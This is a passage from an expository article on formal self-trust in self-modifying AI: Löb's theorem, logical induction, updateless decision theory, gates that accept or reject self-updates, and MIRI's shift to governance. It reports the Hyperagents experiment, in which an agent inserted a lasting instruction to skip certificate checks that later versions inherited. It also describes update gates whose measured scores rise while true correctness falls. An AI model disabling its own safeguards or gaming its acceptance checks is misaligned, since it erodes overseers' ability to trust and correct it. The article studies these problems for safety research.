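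The approach has three defects. First, Kakutani's theorem gives no way of calculating p, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. The other two defects involve a sentence M equivalent to "P(⌜M⌝) < 1". If p(M) were below 1, p would give probability 1 to "P(⌜M⌝) < 1" and therefore to M, so p(M) must be 1. The second defect is that p then gives probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜M⌝) falls short of 1, but also, for each particular margin, such as one in a million, to the statement that the shortfall is smaller. This resembles the ω-inconsistency that McGee found in FS. The third defect is that p meets the requirement but cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it does, because that statement rules out M, which already has probability 1. If P(⌜M⌝) is below some fraction smaller than 1, the general statement implies that P gives probability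 1 to that fact and therefore to M, which contradicts "P(⌜M⌝) < 1".

### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor published *Logical Induction*, which gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves those probabilities over time. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true.

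A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that someone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. As Demski and colleagues explain, this assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly what the bettor knows. With limited time to calculate, it is unclear what that means, because a consequence of one's beliefs may be easy or hard to find. *Logical Induction* therefore requires only that no quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited loss by trading at the algorithm's prices. The algorithm meets this requirement by simulating all such strategies, giving each later one less money. Each day it uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing.

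The result includes a form of self-trust. On day n, the algorithm gives φ a probability of at least about 80%, conditional on its giving φ a probability above 80% on some later day. If it regularly gave less, a trader could buy φ today on that condition and sell it later at a profit. The theorem blurs the 80% cut-off slightly to avoid trouble with sentences like L, which refer to their own price. For a series of such sentences, each about its own price on its own day, the price approaches 1/2.

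Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust, because the trust does not require everything the later self believes to be true. The later self can be wrong about a fifth of the sentences to which it gives 80% probability. The property holds only in the limit, so nothing is guaranteed at any particular time, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It produces only beliefs, so trusting its later beliefs does not yet show that an agent can trust its own later choices.

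A *heuristic estimator* would be a reasoner that revises its estimate of a quantity whenever someone gives it a new argument, even if the argument is not a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that such an estimator could trust itself, in the sense that it would raise its estimate of X when given only an argument that there is an argument that X is large. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but investigating the idea properly requires a clearer picture of how such an estimator would work.

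### Agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues returned to decisions, with agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. They say a property tiles if an agent that has it never prefers to change it. Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10, so an agent that decides using what it now knows will refuse. If it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would make its later self pay.

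*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by judging every choice from the agent's original beliefs. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a *policy*, which fixes a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming *policy fairness*, meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is an equally good one in which the agent only pretends to make the change and then behaves as the modified agent would.

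They found this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes all the choices in advance and no earlier self has to trust a later one. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one response at a time, without necessarily knowing what it will choose in other situations, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you offer it a red and a green button, erase its memory of the choice, and offer the buttons again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too.

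The main theorem shows that UDT 1.0 tiles when such failures do not arise. A self-modification could force the agent to respond to a later observation with some action x.

1. Modifying itself is worth the same as only pretending to do so and then doing x anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best present action combined with the best later action.
3. That in turn is worth no more than the best present action combined with *whatever the agent's decision rule will choose later*.
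4. The agent already knows that it will follow its decision rule, so step 3 describes the value of simply taking the best present action.

The modification is therefore never strictly better. In line with the Vingean principle, the agent needs to know which rule it will follow later, but not what that rule will select.

The agent trusts itself in step 3, and the proof assumes what that step requires. One assumption is that the agent rates a later best choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Another is that the later choice that is best on its own is also best in combination with the present one. The theorem covers only modifications that change a single later response and do not lead to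 further modifications. It also requires an agent that can calculate expectations about its own expectations, which raises the problems that Christiano and his co-authors addressed. Löb's theorem does not appear because the agent proves nothing about its successor, but an assumption about the agent's estimates largely takes the place of the reflection schema.

Demski and colleagues call their theorems mathematical sketches and want to replace the ideal probabilities with ones that an agent could compute. They start from logical induction, which fits updateless choice badly because updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, and in logical induction these are nearly arbitrary. The agent also needs probabilities for its own future beliefs, but a statement that lists all its probabilities on a given day is far longer than any sentence the algorithm has assigned a probability by then. Sam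 Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian Logical Induction* extends the probabilities to these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would allow a more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic", tiling theorem for UDT 1.0.

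## Is research on formal self-trust useful for AI safety?

MIRI's researchers wanted to understand reliable self-modification before anyone built a system that rewrites itself. They did not expect anyone to build an agent that acts only on proofs. Critics doubted that theorems about idealized agents would help with the systems people build. The leading AI systems today are trained neural networks, and engineers test changes to them rather than proving that the changes are safe.

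### Why MIRI thought it mattered

The Löbian obstacle was one problem in a larger programme that MIRI called *highly reliable agent design*. The programme aimed for a complete and principled description of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. It also covered decision theory, probabilities for mathematical statements, and how an agent can learn about a world that contains it.

The argument for the programme assumes that people will be unable to correct some advanced AI systems once they are capable enough. It holds that without a satisfactory account of how such a system should reason, its designers will make mistakes, and even small ones could be disastrous. Soares, who then led MIRI, gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice still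 causes security holes. Soares hoped for theory that would help engineers the way probability theory helps them design learning algorithms. He did not think that an AI system had to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone could run it.

This is a reason to seek basic understanding, but not to start with self-trust. Demski gave a more direct reason to study self-trust in late 2024. If an AI system would remove its own safety constraints given the chance, its developers have to make sure that it never gets the chance. They would be better off with constraints that the system would keep even if it could rewrite itself, and tiling results describe when a system would keep them. Demski also sees tiling as the study of when one mind can justifiably trust another, which includes people trusting AI systems.

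He has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that proving safety properties of a whole system is better than demanding a proof for every action. He concedes that tiling results are far from giving non-obvious advice. He can also imagine researchers working out how an AI system with fixed values can trust its successors without learning much about how people can trust AI systems.

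### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had made a grant to MIRI. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfactory, and that we should worry about an advanced system if we have no account of it that makes us confident it is safe. But he doubted that a better theory of ideal reasoning would provide one.

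One reason was that Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used AIXI, or any similar mathematical definition of an ideal agent, to predict or fix a fault in a real system. An AIXI agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found Fallenstein and Kumar's work on reflection in HOL novel and impressive. Overall, though, Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work.

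Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A disastrous decision would then require a series of steps that people endorse. This approach also suited the machine learning of the time. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's programme would significantly help people build safe AI at about 20% if researchers did little else, and at about 10% given the alternatives. He still wanted somebody to fund it, because few others would and a 10% chance was worth something.

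These percentages are one person's judgement. The lack of support among AI researchers is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Dewey himself thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy although few philosophers had taken it up. His argument that the theory would not fit real systems has held up better. He thought it was least likely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017. A trained network has no list of axioms that could serve as T in the tiling-agents paper, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it directly.

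### From proofs to benchmarks

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 does not require such proofs. It rewrites the code that directs a language model, keeps an archive of versions, and judges them by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that other practical systems have also replaced proof with statistical checks.

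Tests can reveal improvements that nobody knows how to prove. A system that accepts a successor because of its test scores does not need the reflection schema, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. But the scores are only as reliable as the tests, and according to Zhang and colleagues, even the most advanced of these systems still depend on benchmarks and criteria that people supply. Without outside feedback, language models often make their answers worse when they revise them.

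### No gate is right about every update

Self-reference can cause trouble even when no proofs are involved. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and his co-authors consider a *gate*, a program that reads the current version p of a system and a proposed replacement q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects q. For simplicity, they score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. If p outputs 0, a perfect gate would accept q exactly when q scores 1.

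Let q be a program that runs the gate on p and q and then acts contrary to the gate's verdict. Kleene's recursion theorem lets q use its own source code.

1. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement.
2. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

The gate is wrong either way. Moser and his co-authors concede that this is close to Rice's theorem, because once p is fixed, "q is better than p" is a property of what q computes. Their proof also gives an explicit example of a program that the gate misjudges. The proof extends to an easier task, in which a program, the searcher, reads the code that generates proposals and only has to return one improvement if there is any. Suppose the generator proposes copies of p and one program q that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. If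 the searcher picks q, then q is not an improvement, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

Letting the gate flip coins does not get around the theorem if its chance of error must be at most one third on every input, because taking the majority verdict over all possible coin flips would give a perfect gate without coins. Hiding the gate's code makes a program like q harder to find, but the gate would still misjudge it. The theorem is about programs, so it does not apply to a gate that consults a person, but this is no evidence that people would judge every program correctly.

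The result still allows many useful gates. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and neither does one that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine's, if its proof system is sound. The proof-checking gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, because a program can list every pair the gate accepts, but no program can list every real improvement. Showing that q is better than p requires showing that p never outputs 1, and no program can list all the programs that never do. Missing an improvement is safer than accepting a bad update, though too many missed improvements would tempt developers to drop the gate.

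### Time limits and drift

Practical gates run a limited number of tests and stop each one after a fixed time. Under these limits, a gate can be perfect for the score it measures. It runs each proposed program for at most T steps and accepts the first whose score within that time is higher than the current program's. A program that tried to run the gate and do the opposite of its verdict would run out of time and score 0, because the gate itself takes more than T steps.

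A perfect gate for the limited score can still make a system worse. Moser and his co-authors describe a series of programs that answer some tasks correctly in time, some correctly but too late, and the rest wrongly. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
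| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one late answer and makes another late answer wrong. The gate accepts all five updates, and the system ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. This happens even though nobody is trying to cheat the gate and no program refers to itself. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss, but it is unknown how fast such losses could grow if the system adapted to the test schedule.

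The series is artificial, but similar failures occur in practice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside measure fell. This matches the pattern in the table, though the causes may differ.

### What follows for a particular system

Several other papers from 2026 draw conclusions about AI from theorems of logic. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion rests on a theorem about rules that turn each program into its successor. A program is *stable* under such a rule if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. For rules that meet certain conditions,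 no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is stable. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, this is Rice's theorem applied to stability.

He then infers that even if we know that a program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. His own example refutes this. A program there counts as safe if it answers every input, and the successor of any program answers no input except possibly 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always prints "unsafe" is always right about successors. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the original program is safe.

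For other rules the question is undecidable. Suppose the successor of p treats p's answer to 0 as the text of another program. On input y, the successor runs that program for y steps and gives no answer if the program has halted by then. A general method for predicting whether the successor answers every input would then solve the halting problem.

The claim that a certificate lasts only if the system stops changing is also false. One counterexample is a rule by which each successor first runs the old program on input 0 and waits for the answer. If the answer is 0, the successor never answers anything. If it is any other number, the successor adds 1 to the old program's answer on every input. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem. If the first program answers 1 to every input, its successors answer 2, 3, 4 and so on. The system never stops changing, yet a short induction proves that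 every version is safe. Undecidability for programs in general does not rule out such a proof about a particular system.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. But a small program, such as the kernel of a proof assistant, can check a proof about everything a much more complicated program will ever do, even if finding that proof took great intelligence.

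*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that if each new system solves every task its predecessors solved, the gains from one system to the next must shrink towards zero. The share of tasks solved cannot exceed 100%, so at most nine systems can each gain more than ten percentage points. The theorem does not predict when the gains will become small, and they could stay tiny for a thousand versions and then jump. It also assumes that no new version loses an ability, which the drifting programs above do at every step.

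Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of claim more carefully. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that can simulate itself, and they argue that current language models lack complete access to their own workings. They describe the second claim as an assessment of how these models are built, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem alone.

### When a system revises its own gate

The question of self-trust also arises when a system can change how it judges changes. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can modify its own procedure for making improvements and a second agent that does the tasks. Researchers planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally reject. The first agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and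 wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

Löb's theorem does not explain this failure or stop a system from testing a new gate. But someone still has to decide what would count as evidence that the new gate is better, and the old gate's result is a poor guide if the old gate is faulty. Work on tiling is about this decision, although the 2013 constructions, which use chains of theories, help little with it.

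One could avoid the problem by never letting the system touch the gate. Demski doubts that this is enough for trained systems. When people do not know which algorithm a network has learned, they cannot rule out that parts of it have their own aims, including aims about self-improvement. Nobody has shown that tiling theorems would help in that case either, since they describe agents whose decision rule is known.

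### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI began to focus on agent foundations, the research that included the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. According to MIRI (2024), it started to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public communication and governance in 2023. In the *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) reported that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and had more hope for an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

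MIRI (2024) then announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered refocusing the team or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. At the end of the year, MIRI judged that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

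MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since worked to raise the alarm about superintelligent AI. Its research now concerns governance. In August and September 2026, its Technical Governance Team wrote about verifying how AI developers use their computing power, and about legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training. MIRI also proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

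Dewey expected other technical research to make the theory unnecessary, while MIRI stopped because its leaders concluded that no technical research would be finished in time. A MIRI employee, speaking personally during the 2025 fundraiser, still called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". If governments agreed to a long halt, lack of time would no longer be a reason against such research, but Dewey's doubts about whether it applies would remain. Others who favour mathematical work on safety say that nobody knows how much time there is, that such work costs little, and that it needs different people from those who experiment on language models.

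Few people have acted on these arguments. In late 2024 Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He was looking for collaborators who could spare ten hours a week, and he had no funding for the project.
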